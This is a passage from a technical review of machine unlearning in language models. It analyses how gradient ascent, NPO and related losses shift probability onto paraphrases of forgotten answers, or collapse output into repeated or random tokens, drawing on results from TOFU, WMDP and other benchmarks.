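apart from a term that is the same for every $z$. The third token's probability does not appear in this product because the softmax denominator cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from the other. Gradient ascent on a forget token has no preferred response, so the denominator stays, and the competitors' average row takes the place of $w_{y^+}$. The theorem is therefore about preference pairs and does not cover unlearning, although both results come from the same chain-rule step.

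Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on one prompt at a time, with each prompt asking whether the model agreed with a statement. In OLMo-1B, training to prefer "No" over "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 on average over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. They explain that the output head's rows for "No" and "Never" have much in common, so the difference between the rows can point mostly in directions unrelated to "No", and a token with the opposite meaning may line up with that difference. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", probability moved to variants of "Yes" such as the lower-case form.

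In unlearning, the competitors' average includes the rows of close alternatives to the forget token, which pull the hidden state towards them. Subtracting the forget token's row pushes the hidden state away from everything that resembles that token. Which effect is stronger depends on the output head, so this route alone does not predict whether a synonym will become the most likely token.

A fixed head also doesn't stop a token from gaining everywhere. If a late layer could only add one common vector to every hidden state, the gradient-ascent step for that vector would be

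$$\eta \sum_v \left( \sum_i p_v^{(i)} - N_v \right) w_v$$

The expected-minus-actual counts also act as weights on the rows. If the model predicted line breaks too often for the forget text, their weight would pull the common vector towards the line-break row. The line-break logit would then rise in every context, unless that row overlapped too much with rows that the counts push down. Like the first count formula, this calculation still needs to be tested.

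### What forget and retain prompts share

The last calculation assumes that different contexts share a path to the same token. Kim, Shen and colleagues report that they do in *Break the Output Geometry for Large Language Model Unlearning*. They tracked a target token's logit from layer to layer and found that its build-up depended more on the output token than on the query. They also report that hidden states that produce the same token vary only in directions perpendicular to that token's row, and they call the set of these states the same-output plane.

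If this were exactly true, a token would have the same logit in every context that produces it, so it can hold only approximately. Even so, it helps explain why unlearning can affect retained answers. When gradient ascent lowers "Historical" after a question about Carmen Montenegro, it either weakens the row of "Historical" or moves hidden states away from that row. Either change can also lower "Historical" for a retained author who writes historical fiction, because that prediction relies on the same row and a similar hidden state. The proposed remedy moves only the forget input off the plane, along the token's row, by a margin calculated from the model's statistics for other targets. On TOFU, it gave a better trade-off between forgetting and retaining.

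### Where the change shows up in the network

In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to locate the effect of unlearning by undoing parts of it. They used DPO and the gradient-difference loss to unlearn ten well-known concepts in each of two models, LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B. Then they restored one kind of component at a time, usually in windows of five consecutive layers.

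Much of the analysis concerns the MLP, the part of each layer that processes every text position separately. Its output is a sum of stored value vectors, each multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the input. Researchers often treat the value vectors as storing facts and the coefficients as retrieving them. A recovery score measured how closely the restored model's next-token logits matched the original model's over 30 generated tokens. A score of 1 means the logits match, and 0 means they are no closer than before the restoration.

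| What Hong and colleagues restored | Recovery score |
|---|---|
| Value vectors, in any layers | below 0.001 |
| Attention outputs, from the 15th layer on | above 0.3 |
| Attention outputs, from the 27th layer on | above 0.4 |
| MLP coefficients in the last two or three layers | 0.8 or more |
| Coefficients and attention outputs together | above 0.9 at the peak |

The high score for the last few layers shows that the late MLPs pass the effect on to the logits, but not which layers' weight changes caused it. Unlike value vectors, which are weights, coefficients are activations that the model computes afresh for every prompt. Hong and colleagues restored them by inserting values that the original model had computed with all its original layers. The weight changes that altered the coefficients could therefore be in the same layers or much earlier ones. Hong and colleagues also found that restoring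 attention outputs partly restored the final coefficients.

Hong and colleagues set the output head aside because it had hardly changed, with a cosine similarity above 0.999 between the original and unlearned versions. Even a change this small could affect the forget logits. A cosine of exactly 0.999 allows a row to move sideways by about 4.5 per cent of its length, and gradient ascent moves rows along the forget hidden states, which is the most effective direction for changing those logits. If a row's cosine with the hidden state is 0.1, a move of that size along the hidden state would change the logit by nearly half its value. A single figure for the whole matrix could also hide larger changes in the few rows that belong to forget tokens. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that such small changes might still matter, but they did not test this by restoring the head.

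Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, extended TOFU to five languages and compared hidden states before and after unlearning in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B. Hidden states barely changed in the early and middle layers but diverged in the late ones. The second route is therefore active, because the output head receives a different vector than it did before unlearning. However, their main objective was DPO with "I don't know" answers as the preferred response, which trains the late layers toward a specific target, and gradient ascent has no such target.

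This suggests that training only the late layers might be enough, and the sizes of the gradients also support that expectation. Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, summed the absolute gradients of the forget loss in each layer of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B-beta and found a sharp rise in the last two layers. *Less is More* (2026), which compares edits to different layers of LLaMA3.2-1B, gives the usual intuition that later hidden states feed the output head more directly and so affect the output sooner.

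But when Guo and colleagues trained only the last two layers, unlearning was weak. They also applied their own unlearning procedure only to the blocks nearest the output, and accuracy on the forget questions did not fall significantly. (They call these blocks "head layers", but they are ordinary transformer layers, not the output head.) They suspect that the large gradients reflect the last layers' role in producing output more than knowledge stored there.

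A gradient measures how fast the loss changes for a tiny change in the weights, not how much training those weights alone can change the model, particularly when a retain term opposes damage elsewhere. Guo and colleagues also measured forgetting by multiple-choice accuracy. Late layers could make the wording of an answer much less likely while leaving the model able to pick that answer from a list, so their result is weaker evidence about redistribution than about knowledge. Together with Hong and colleagues' restorations, the result suggests that the late layers transmit most of the change but their weights do not produce all of it.

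### Formation and readout

In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) offer a way to distinguish the layers that produce an answer from those that pass it on. They fine-tuned one Llama-3.1-8B model on all of TOFU and another, the retrained model in this experiment, on TOFU without 5 per cent of its authors. Then they ran the retrained model on questions about the missing authors. At one layer, they replaced its hidden state at the last text position with the first model's and let the retrained model's remaining layers finish the computation.

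On its own, the retrained model predicted 61 per cent of the forget tokens correctly under teacher forcing, presumably because many of them belong to stock phrases. With the transplanted hidden state, it predicted all of them. Since only that one vector came from the model trained on the forget set, the vector must already have determined the answer. Kim and colleagues call the earlier stage formation and the later one readout.

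A transplant just below the output head would almost certainly succeed, so the perfect score matters less than how early in the network transplants start to work. Kim and colleagues define the boundary for each token as the first layer from which transplants succeed at that layer and every later one. The boundary's depth varied widely between inputs. For many facts, a model that never learned them can still read them out from a transplant partway up the network, so readout seems to be a general ability that retraining leaves in place. The push from gradient ascent on the final logits passes through both the layers that read out a fact and the earlier layers that form it.

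They also applied existing unlearning losses at the boundary layer, which they estimated for each input. They used the model's own output head to turn the hidden state at that layer into logits, then computed the usual loss from them. Each input's gradient reaches only the layers up to its boundary, but another input with a later boundary can still change some of the layers above.

| Loss | Forget quality, final logits | Forget quality, boundary | Utility, final logits | Utility, boundary |
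|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.0000000036 | 0.00012 | 0.797 | 0.944 |
| NPO | 0.394 | 0.545 | 0.859 | 0.945 |
| SimNPO (NPO without a reference model) | 0.003 | 0.112 | 0.875 | 0.940 |

Utility is the average ROUGE-L recall on retained and control questions, and the retrained model scored 0.943. Leaving the readout layers unchanged restored utility to about that level for all three methods. Forgetting did not get worse in any of these single runs, although gradient difference still fell far short of the 0.05 threshold for forget quality. This suggests that, at least on TOFU, these losses do not depend on changing the readout layers, and that those changes may cause much of the damage to retained answers.

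### Runs that leave the head alone

Many unlearning experiments don't train the output head. To save memory, they use LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added alongside some of them. These matrices usually go in the attention and MLP layers, and the head stays frozen unless the experimenter includes it. With the head frozen, the first route is unavailable, and probability can move between tokens only through changes in the hidden states. Any squeezing or collapse to one token in such a run therefore comes from the second route, even if the paper's theory treats the head as the trained part.

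The cleanest way to separate the routes in a fully fine-tuned model would be to restore the original output head and measure how much of the forget tokens' probability returns, but no such result seems to have been published for gradient ascent. The nearest substitute is GROM, whose main edit changes only MLP matrices in a few late layers. It pushes their output away from the forget token's row in the output head, so it follows the second route without the pull towards the competitors' average. On the 5 per cent TOFU split with LLaMA2-7B-Chat, this reduced the average probability of the forget answers to about zero, compared with 0.15 for a model trained without the forget set. Suppression therefore doesn't require changes to the head, even when it goes further than retraining would.

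Batorski and colleagues also solved for an edit to the head alone. In a plot of the main directions of variation, the forget logits moved visibly while the retain logits stayed nearly fixed. They don't report forgetting scores for that edit, but the plot suggests that the head can separate the two sets when the method holds retained outputs in place. Unconstrained gradient ascent tends to spread its effect to every context, as the count formula predicts, but a constraint on retained text can counteract this.

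In all these cases the push travels through the output head, because a change in the hidden state can affect the probabilities only through the head's rows. The head's own weights need not change, and in runs with a frozen head they don't. For full fine-tuning, the only evidence about the head's weights is one cosine similarity, which shows that they changed little but not how much that change contributed to the effect. Whether or not it is trained, the head determines which tokens rise together, and a theory that treats the logits as independent omits this.

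## How negative preference optimization leaves probability on close alternatives

For any one response, negative preference optimization (NPO) pushes the logits in the same direction as gradient ascent. But the push weakens as the response becomes less likely than it was under the original model, so later steps leave much of the probability where the early steps put it. In experiments on TOFU, this is often on rewordings of the forgotten answer.

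### How the push fades

As before, $r$ is the response's current probability divided by its probability under the original model. The NPO loss for one response is $\frac{2}{\beta}\log(1 + r^\beta)$, and its derivative with respect to $\log r$ is the NPO weight, $2r^\beta/(1 + r^\beta)$. Because the original model stays fixed, $\log r$ has the same gradient as $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, so NPO's gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by this weight. Zhang and colleagues also prove that NPO's gradient approaches that of gradient ascent as $\beta$ goes to zero.

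The table gives the weight for $\beta = 0.1$, a common choice. Falls in log-probability are in nats (natural-logarithm units), so a fall of 20 nats divides the response's probability by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. The last two columns assume that each full-strength step lowers the log-probability by 1 nat.

| Fall (nats) | NPO weight | Gradient-ascent steps to get there | NPO steps to get there |
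|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 10 | 14 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 20 | 42 |
| 50 | 0.013 | 50 | about 760 |
| 100 | 0.00009 | 100 | about 110,000 |

A fall of 20 nats is the total for the whole response. In a 20-token answer, it averages 1 nat per token, which lowers a token's probability from 0.95 to 0.35. That token could still be the most likely one at its position. Longer answers reach the same total with a smaller average fall per token. After an average fall of 1 nat per token, a 10-token answer still has a weight of 0.54, but a 50-token answer has a weight of only 0.013.

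The choice of $\beta$ matters just as much. After the log-probability of the text being unlearned falls by 20 nats, the gradient weight is 0.54 if $\beta = 0.05$ and 0.00009 if $\beta = 0.5$. Li and colleagues searched values from 0.05 to 1 when tuning NPO, so two NPO runs can differ greatly in how long they keep lowering that text's probability.

NPO also applies the same weight to every token in a response, including tokens that unlearning has hardly affected. Gradient ascent pushes a forget token's logit down in proportion to one minus its probability, so a token at 0.998 starts with a push of only 0.002. Before that token's probability falls much, less certain tokens lose probability and lower the weight for the whole response. NPO may therefore leave some probability on the forget tokens themselves.

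*CALIBURN* (2026) reports token probabilities before and after NPO on Harry Potter text. "McG" and "erva", pieces of the name Minerva McGonagall, started above 0.99 and changed by about 0.1 per cent or less. "Tom" started at 0.90 and lost 31 per cent of its probability. The slow start could explain this contrast, but not why "phoenix", which started at 0.67, gained 10 per cent. The sample is also small, with only four hand-picked tokens, and comes from a paper that proposes a rival method.

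The step counts in the table assume plain gradient descent. In a long run, AdamW's rescaling of gradients could cancel much of the shrinkage. With common settings, its estimate of gradient size covers roughly the last thousand steps. A TOFU run may last only 70 steps, so the large early gradients still reduce the size of later updates.

### The same path at a different speed

When a single response is being unlearned with small enough plain gradient steps, negative preference optimization (NPO) and gradient ascent take a model through the same sequence of weights, whatever its architecture, because they differ only in step length. Any close alternative that NPO leaves with a high probability also had that probability at some point during gradient ascent, which then kept changing the weights.

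With many responses, NPO's weights also change the direction of the combined update. Suppose the log-probability of one response has fallen by 50 nats and that of another by 5. At $\beta = 0.1$ their weights are 0.013 and 0.76, so NPO acts almost entirely on the second. Gradient ascent keeps pushing the first down at full strength, which also affects other prompts through shared parameters.

Adding a retain term moves NPO's path further from gradient ascent's, because the retain gradient makes up a growing share of the update as NPO's weights on the forget examples fall. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu et al., 2026) links this balance between the retain and forget gradients to its finding that NPO stops while forget tokens still have a larger margin over their strongest competitors than in a retrained model.

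Zhang and colleagues proved the difference in speed for binary logistic regression, with plain gradient descent and nearly perpendicular forget examples. The distance from the starting weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. The weights keep moving under both methods. NPO's loss can't fall below zero, but the log-probability of the forget response has no lower limit and keeps falling, though more and more slowly. The theorem can't show which competitors gain probability, because with two classes there is only one competitor.

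Their TOFU experiments with Llama-2-7B-chat showed a similar contrast. They used KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, to track how far predictions on the forget set had moved from the original model's. The divergence grew very rapidly under gradient ascent but levelled off under NPO.

Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that NPO does better than gradient ascent because of its reweighting across responses as well as the difference in speed. If speed were the only difference, gradient ascent stopped at the right moment should do as well as NPO. But when the task was to forget 5 or 10 per cent of the authors, only NPO-based methods passed the 0.05 threshold for forget quality, even with every method plotted at its best epoch. At 1 per cent, gradient ascent's forget quality peaked at the sixth step and then dropped sharply. Zhang and colleagues evaluated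 the larger tasks only once per epoch, which is about seven steps at 5 per cent, so they could have missed a brief peak there.

### Likely paraphrases gain

Li and colleagues measured which responses gain probability, using the 10 per cent forget split of TOFU. They sampled alternative answers from the original model with beam search, which builds up several likely continuations in parallel, and sorted them by probability into a top 20 per cent, a middle 40 per cent and a bottom 40 per cent. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, to rate how close each answer was in meaning to the answer to be forgotten.

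The most likely answers were also the closest in meaning. The NPO model's answers scored only slightly below this top group and above the middle group. The retrained model's answers scored considerably lower than the NPO model's.

Li and colleagues also tracked the log-probability of each group during unlearning. Gradient ascent and NPO both first raised the log-probability of the most likely group, as the squeezing effect predicts. This gain later disappeared under gradient ascent as the model broke down, but it lasted under NPO, as expected if NPO follows gradient ascent's path but nearly stops early on.

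The experiment has two weaknesses. First, beam search finds likely answers, so even the bottom group consists of fairly plausible sentences. The comparison can therefore show that NPO favours paraphrases over other plausible answers, but not how much probability went to unrelated tokens. Second, the judge's instructions confusingly describe a score of 5 as a success in an evaluation of unlearning, but define it as identical meaning. The judge probably followed the definition, since it gave the most likely answers the highest scores. The log-probability curves do not depend on the judge's scores.

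In one example, the question is which language the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in. The answer to forget was "Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience." After NPO, Llama 3.2 1B answered, "She mainly writes in English."

| TOFU measure | Original model | After NPO |
|---|---|---|
| Length-adjusted probability of the true answer | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L | 1.00 | 0.20 |
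| One minus the truth ratio | 0.63 | 0.34 |

Lower values indicate more forgetting on all three measures, so the scores suggest substantial forgetting even though the model still outputs the fact. The drop from 0.98 to 0.06 is an average fall of about 2.8 nats per token. If the answer has about 20 tokens and $\beta$ is 0.1, the total fall is 56 nats and the weight is about 0.007. NPO would then have almost stopped lowering this answer's probability while the model was still outputting the fact.

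Zhai and colleagues expected a synonym to replace the target word, but here the word itself remained. Under teacher forcing, NPO lowered the probability of "English" only when it followed the words of the original answer. The unlearned model opened with "She" instead, and training had never penalized "English" in that context. An invented calculation that ignores every token except the opening and the name of the language shows how much this can matter.

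| Probability | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The answer opens with the author's name | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| "English" follows that opening | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| The answer opens with "She" | 0.04 | 0.65 |
| "English" follows "She" | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| "English" by either route | 0.98 | 0.57 |

The original answer is now 63 times less likely, but the model still outputs "English" more than half the time. The competing token that gained the most probability was "She", which contains no information about the language. Shared weights should also lower the probability of "English" after "She", by an amount that depends on how similar the hidden states are in the two contexts.

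Li and colleagues give further examples, but some are weaker evidence of retained knowledge. After NPO, a model still connected Wei-Jun Chen's work with Taipei, but the question had mentioned Taipei. The same applies to an answer about an author born in Baghdad. By contrast, another NPO model still produced the invented title "The Village That Vanished", which was not in the question and would be hard to guess. The comparison with the retrained model is better evidence than any single example because it shows how much similarity comes from guessing and from repeating the question.

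### A steady direction without a stated target

NPO's loss contains no replacement answer, but its updates could still lead consistently to one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, tested this with a method they call endpoint probing. They first let the fully unlearned model answer a set of prompts, always taking the most likely next token. These answers are the endpoints. The endpoint loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}$, is the ordinary training loss on them. At each checkpoint saved during the run, they computed

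$$\delta = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{end}} \cdot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}$$

A small gradient step on the NPO loss with learning rate $\eta$ changes the endpoint loss by about $-\eta\delta$. If the score $\delta$ is positive, the step lowers the endpoint loss and makes the final model's answers more likely.

Wang and colleagues ran NPO on the 5 per cent forget split of TOFU with Llama 3.2 models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, using $\beta = 0.1$ and no retain term. Each run lasted 70 steps, with a checkpoint every ten. The prompts were rephrased versions of the forget questions, so their exact wording was not in the NPO training data. The average scores over three runs were positive across the checkpoints for both models, which they interpret as evidence of a stable implicit target.

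Some of this result follows from how the test works. The final model gives its own answers a high probability, so if the original model gave them less, the updates must have raised their probability on balance. It is more informative that the scores stayed positive throughout, because a run that first moved towards one set of answers and later switched to another could have negative scores early on. Positive scores are also not guaranteed, since the same test gave scores slightly below zero for PPO, a reinforcement learning method.

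Running the probe on gradient ascent would be a useful comparison, because in Li and colleagues' curves, gradient ascent first raises the probability of paraphrases and then lowers it. If the run ended in gibberish, its early updates might well point away from the endpoints.

Positive scores in endpoint probing support the claim that NPO moves in a consistent direction, but they don't show what the final answers contain. The scores would also be positive if NPO moved steadily towards a repeated comma. Evidence that NPO leads to close alternatives has to come from elsewhere, such as the likelihood groups and the finding in *ReLearn* that the original second choice became the first.

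### When unrelated tokens gain instead

Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) describe a very different outcome in *Unlearners Can Lie*. They applied NPO, gradient ascent and other methods to Zephyr-7B-beta and Llama3-8B to remove the hazardous biology knowledge covered by WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice benchmark. After NPO and gradient ascent, a few tokens held nearly all the next-token probability at the start of each answer. Gu and colleagues describe these tokens as often rare or irrelevant to the question. In open-ended answers, NPO produced repeated tokens.

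A concentrated distribution does not by itself contradict Li and colleagues, since squeezing probability onto one close alternative also produces one. Whether there is a contradiction depends on which token is most probable. Gu and colleagues tested this by adding a fifth option, E, to the questions. Models unlearned with NPO often chose E when it read "I don't know", but they also chose it when it contained an irrelevant sentence about the weather in California.

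When Gu and colleagues shuffled the options, the NPO model chose "I don't know" 19 per cent of the time and the irrelevant sentence 18 per cent. A model that always answered "E" would choose each about 20 per cent of the time, because each would be option E that often. "E" is at least a suitable kind of token for a multiple-choice answer, but the model seems to have chosen it regardless of the option's content.

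Li and colleagues tracked alternative answers to the same questions that appear in TOFU's question-and-answer forget set. Gu and colleagues measured how unlearning spreads to prompts that the loss never scored, because WMDP's multiple-choice questions are separate from its plain-text forget set. On such prompts, a token can gain probability from the combined effect of the whole forget set, even if it was never a close alternative to any particular forget token.

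TOFU models have also learned each answer well enough to reword it fluently. A passage of biology text may have no dominant paraphrase for the early unlearning steps to favour. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tests it.

NPO also seems to do more damage on WMDP than on TOFU. In Li and colleagues' experiments on WMDP, it lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, from 0.58 to 0.44, where guessing would give 0.25. On the 10 per cent TOFU split, it lowered the utility score of Llama 3.1 8B only from 0.73 to 0.70, although the score of Llama 3.2 1B fell from 0.71 to 0.58. The two measures are not directly comparable, but the results fit with NPO's effects spreading further beyond the forget set on WMDP. All these runs included a retain term, so including one does not guarantee that the damage stays small.

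Zhang and colleagues varied the weight of the retain term from 0 to 5 on the 10 per cent TOFU split. Utility rose throughout, while forget quality rose until the weight reached 2 and then declined. In their sample answers, the model produced familiar sentences with the wrong details. They suggest this happens because the retain term preserves sentence templates while NPO removes particular facts.

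The retain term may matter more than NPO's fading weight for keeping probability on close alternatives. Li and colleagues also tested the gradient-difference loss, which combines gradient ascent with a retain term. The resulting model still answered that Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in English, and it changed "The Village That Vanished" to "The Village That Crumbled". Only one word of the title changed, to a close alternative, even though the gradient-ascent part of the loss never fades.

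In all of these settings, NPO's update also affects tokens other than the forget token. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) compares NPO with a loss that directly lowers only the logits of selected target tokens, and finds that NPO disturbs the logits more on both the forget set and the retain set. This is expected because NPO pushes competing tokens up and because different prompts share the same weights.

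Under NPO, close alternatives gained probability in the TOFU experiments, where short, well-learned answers had likely rewordings, while unrelated tokens gained probability on WMDP, where the forget set was general text and the test used different prompts. Neither result therefore describes NPO in general. The experiments also differ in their models and training settings, so we can't tell from them which difference matters most. Separating the causes would require changing the forget text, the retain weight and $\beta$ one at a time in the same model, and recording which token ranks first at each position.

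## How continued gradient ascent ends in repeated or random tokens

Gradient ascent continues to update the model at almost full strength for as long as training lasts, whereas NPO's updates shrink as the forget response becomes less likely. Under gradient ascent, the model eventually stops producing sensible text. It may repeat one word endlessly, or its probability may spread over unrelated tokens. Explaining this requires considering the weights that different positions share and how the model generates text, because the loss at a single position is not enough to explain it.

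### A push that does not fade

The downward push on the forget token's logit, $\eta(1 - p_y)$, approaches its maximum of $\eta$ as the token's probability $p_y$ approaches zero. Yin and colleagues note that the loss has no stationary point, meaning that training would not settle at any setting of the weights.

Zhang and colleagues show how fast the weights drift in a classifier that multiplies an input vector $x$ by a weight matrix and applies softmax. When the probability of an example's label is already near zero, the gradient for that label's row of weights is approximately $x$. Each step then subtracts about $\eta x$ from the row and lowers the logit by about $\eta \lVert x \rVert^2$, so the weights drift at a steady rate. Zhang and colleagues also proved this steady drift for binary logistic regression. They conclude that gradient ascent may at first bring a model closer to the retrained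 one but must eventually carry it far past. They think some divergence is probably unavoidable, because unlearning has to undo training, and see the speed as the problem.

The genre example with free logits shows how a constant push changes probabilities. The table continues that run beyond the fifth step with the same step size.

| Steps | Probability of "Romance" | Odds of "Romance" over "Historical" |
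|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.92 | 54 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.9994 | 1 million to 1 |
| 15 | 0.999996 | 22 billion to 1 |

By the end, each step lowers the logit of "Historical" by 1 and raises the logit of "Romance" by 1, which multiplies the odds of "Romance" over "Historical" by $e^2$, or about 7.4. The answer margin, which is the log-probability of the forget token minus that of its strongest competitor, falls by 2 per step and never levels off.

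The probabilities, however, have almost stopped changing. If the logits were free parameters, gradient ascent would settle on "Romance", and further training would make no visible difference. The gibberish must therefore come from shared weights. Long after the answer to the forget prompt has changed, each full-strength step keeps changing the output head and the hidden states, which the model also uses for every other prompt.

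### The collapse in actual runs

Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse. When they ran gradient ascent alone on the 5 per cent TOFU split, model utility quickly dropped to zero. Forget quality improved very briefly and then dropped, and the model's answers turned into gibberish.

In a July 2026 paper, Yin and colleagues logged a gradient-ascent run step by step, using one training example per step. They started from a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model that had already been trained with a variant of NPO. That variant had changed little, since the model still scored 0.89 out of 1 averaged over four memorization measures. Within about ten steps, the loss on retained text had risen into the hundreds, and the answer margin was falling towards minus infinity.

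For comparison, a model that spread its probability evenly over Llama 3's roughly 128,000 tokens would have a loss of about 11.8 per token. If the logged loss is the usual average per token, the model did far worse than this. It must then have given nearly all its probability to tokens that were wrong for the retained text, but the loss alone can't tell us whether that probability went mostly to one token or was spread over many.

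Yin and colleagues evaluated a gradient-ascent model whose utility was 0.000 and whose output was noise. Utility here is a harmonic mean, so a single score near zero can pull it to zero, and the figure makes the finding look more precise than it is. They treated gradient ascent as a degenerate case and left it out of their comparison of 14 methods.

Li and colleagues give an example of such output from Llama 3.2 1B. When asked about the professions of the parents of Takashi Nakamura, one of TOFU's invented authors, the original model answered that his father was a mechanic and his mother a florist. After gradient ascent, it wrote "always" over and over. The probability of the true answer, ROUGE-L and one minus the truth ratio were all 0.00, so by these measures the model had forgotten the answer completely.

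Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, measured how often different methods end this way. They removed 10 per cent of TOFU from Llama-2-7B-chat and recorded the share of gibberish among the answers to the 400 forget questions. Their comparison includes three methods that are new here:

- SCRUB alternates between moving away from the original model's predictions on the forget set and staying close to them on the retain set.
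- SCRN uses second-order information about the loss.
- DareU, their own method, uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that a classifier does not trace to the forgotten authors.

| Method | Gibberish answers | Typical gibberish | ROUGE-L on retained questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 100% | One token repeated | 0.001 |
| SCRUB | 45.25% | Fragments of words and punctuation | 0.302 |
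| NPO | 23.58% | Repeated sentences | 0.318 |
| SCRN | 10.75% | – | 0.270 |
| DareU | 4.08% | Repeated phrases | 0.797 |
| Gradient difference | 0% | – | 0.601 |
| Training on "I don't know" | 0% | – | 0.804 |
| Fine-tuning on retained data only | 0% | – | 0.887 |
| Retraining | 0% | – | 0.917 |

A low gibberish rate is not evidence of forgetting. After fine-tuning on retained data, the model produced no gibberish but still scored 0.77 on the forget questions, down from 0.91. After gradient ascent, the model scored almost zero on retained questions too, so the collapse had spread far beyond the answers that training made less likely. NPO produced gibberish in almost a quarter of answers, which fits the view that its fading weight slows the collapse but does not always prevent it.

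Gradient difference pushes down the forget token's probability as strongly as gradient ascent does, but with its retain term the gibberish rate was 0 per cent instead of 100. A push that never fades therefore need not cause collapse if something opposes it.

The retain term does not always prevent the model from breaking down. In another experiment by Lu and colleagues, the retain set also contained 400 paraphrased forget examples, so the retain and forget terms conflicted. Gradient difference then reduced ROUGE-L to 0.003 on the forget questions and 0.101 on the retained ones. Yin and colleagues found a similar breakdown in their 8-billion-parameter model, where gradient difference left ROUGE-L at 0.09 or below on questions about real authors and world facts.

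Gradient ascent can also degrade a model without causing complete collapse. When Lu and colleagues used it to remove a set of scientific abstracts from Llama-2-7B-chat, ROUGE-L on the retained abstracts fell from 0.90 to 0.28.

Lu and colleagues argue that the objective may favour collapsed models. They compare the log-likelihoods of three answers under the original model: −0.007 for the original answer, −1.00 for the retrained model's answer, and −1.50, the lowest, for a collapsed model's "keen keen keen". But the gradient-ascent loss depends only on the current model's probability of the true answer, not on how likely generated answers are under the original model, so it permits gibberish without specifically rewarding it.

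### One dominant token or a flat spread

*ReLearn* compares the five most likely next tokens before and after unlearning on KnowUnDo, a dataset of invented personal details. Before unlearning, Llama-2-7B-chat gave substantial probability to several tokens. After negative preference optimization (NPO), the token that had been second most likely ranked first. After gradient ascent, neither of the original top two tokens ranked first, and the probability had spread over random tokens.

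The paper interprets this as two stages, in which training first lowers the probability of the forget token, so the runner-up becomes the most likely token, and then lowers the runner-up's probability too. However, the order is an inference, because the evidence comes from two finished models trained with different losses, not from successive checkpoints of one run. Li and colleagues' curves from single runs offer some support for this order, since gradient ascent first raised the probability of likely paraphrases and later lowered it.

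At any one position, gradient ascent raises the logit of every competitor, including the runner-up, so the runner-up can lose probability only through shared weights, for example because it is the forget token at another position. Suppose the forget set contains the addresses of one person in Bogotá and another in Lima. Each city may be the runner-up in the other's record, and training lowers the probability of each city in its own record. If the hidden states at the two positions are similar, both cities lose probability in both records, and unrelated tokens gain it.

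Unlike Llama, Gemma-2-2b-it started with a single high peak on the target token. Unlearning removed the peak and left a more uniform distribution over random tokens, in which no runner-up became dominant. In the analyses of both models, "gradient ascent" and "NPO" include a retain loss and SURE, which updates only the parameters most relevant to forgetting, so the results may differ from those of gradient ascent alone.

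*Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used four methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, to make a model forget copyrighted code. Forget quality reached about 90 per cent, but general coding performance fell by more than 60 per cent. Some outputs collapsed to frequent tokens, such as a line break or a special marker used in training code models. In other cases the model refused to write code or made syntax errors.

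These example outputs don't include measured probabilities, so they don't show how much probability the frequent tokens had. Jiang and colleagues attribute the failures to the strict syntax of code, but that can't be the whole explanation, because gradient ascent also makes models repeat tokens endlessly on TOFU, which is in plain English.

No one seems to have tested what determines whether gradient ascent ends in one dominant token or a flat spread. It may depend on how far ahead the leading competitor is at the start. Suppose the forget token has already lost its probability and 100 competitors remain, one of them 10 per cent more likely than each of the others. With free logits and $\eta = 1$, the leader takes about 240 steps to reach half of the total probability. After 70 steps, the length of some TOFU runs, it is still at 1.2 per cent. By contrast, "Romance", which started four times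 as likely as "Crime", passed one half in three steps.

Gemma's flatter distribution fits this calculation if many tokens had nearly equal probabilities below its single peak. Llama's spread over random tokens does not fit, because Llama had a strong second-most-likely token whose lead over the rest should have grown. This suggests that the spread in Llama comes from shared weights.

Another possible explanation is that the winning token competes at many positions where it is not the true next token. By the count formula for the output head, a token gains in other contexts if the model predicts it more often than it occurs in the forget text. The special marker from code training fits this explanation well, since it should rarely be the correct next token in ordinary code. The line break fits less well, because code contains one on almost every line and gradient ascent lowers its probability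 each time. "Always" and "keen" are far from the most frequent tokens in English, so the collapse does not simply end at the most common token. Testing this explanation would require the expected and actual counts for the winning tokens, which none of these studies report.

Repeated and random tokens can also occur in the same model. In *ReLearn*, gradient ascent spread the next-token distribution over random tokens, but the model also produced repetitive text such as "at at". A model can have a flat distribution at one position and still repeat endlessly later, because the generation process is a further cause of repetition.

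### Promotion and loops

A model can repeat a word because training has made that token the most likely one in every context. It can also get stuck in a loop during free generation, where each repeat becomes part of the context and makes the next one more likely. Once the word has appeared, such a loop can occur even if training didn't promote the token in other contexts.

Research on repetition loops is older than most work on language-model unlearning. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) studied a 750-million-parameter model that they had trained in the ordinary way on Wikipedia text. They repeated a sentence up to 100 times in the context and recorded each token's probability at every repeat. More than 90 per cent of the tokens were more likely the second time than the first. For example, "oranges" is more likely after "I love oranges. I love" than after "I love"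 alone.

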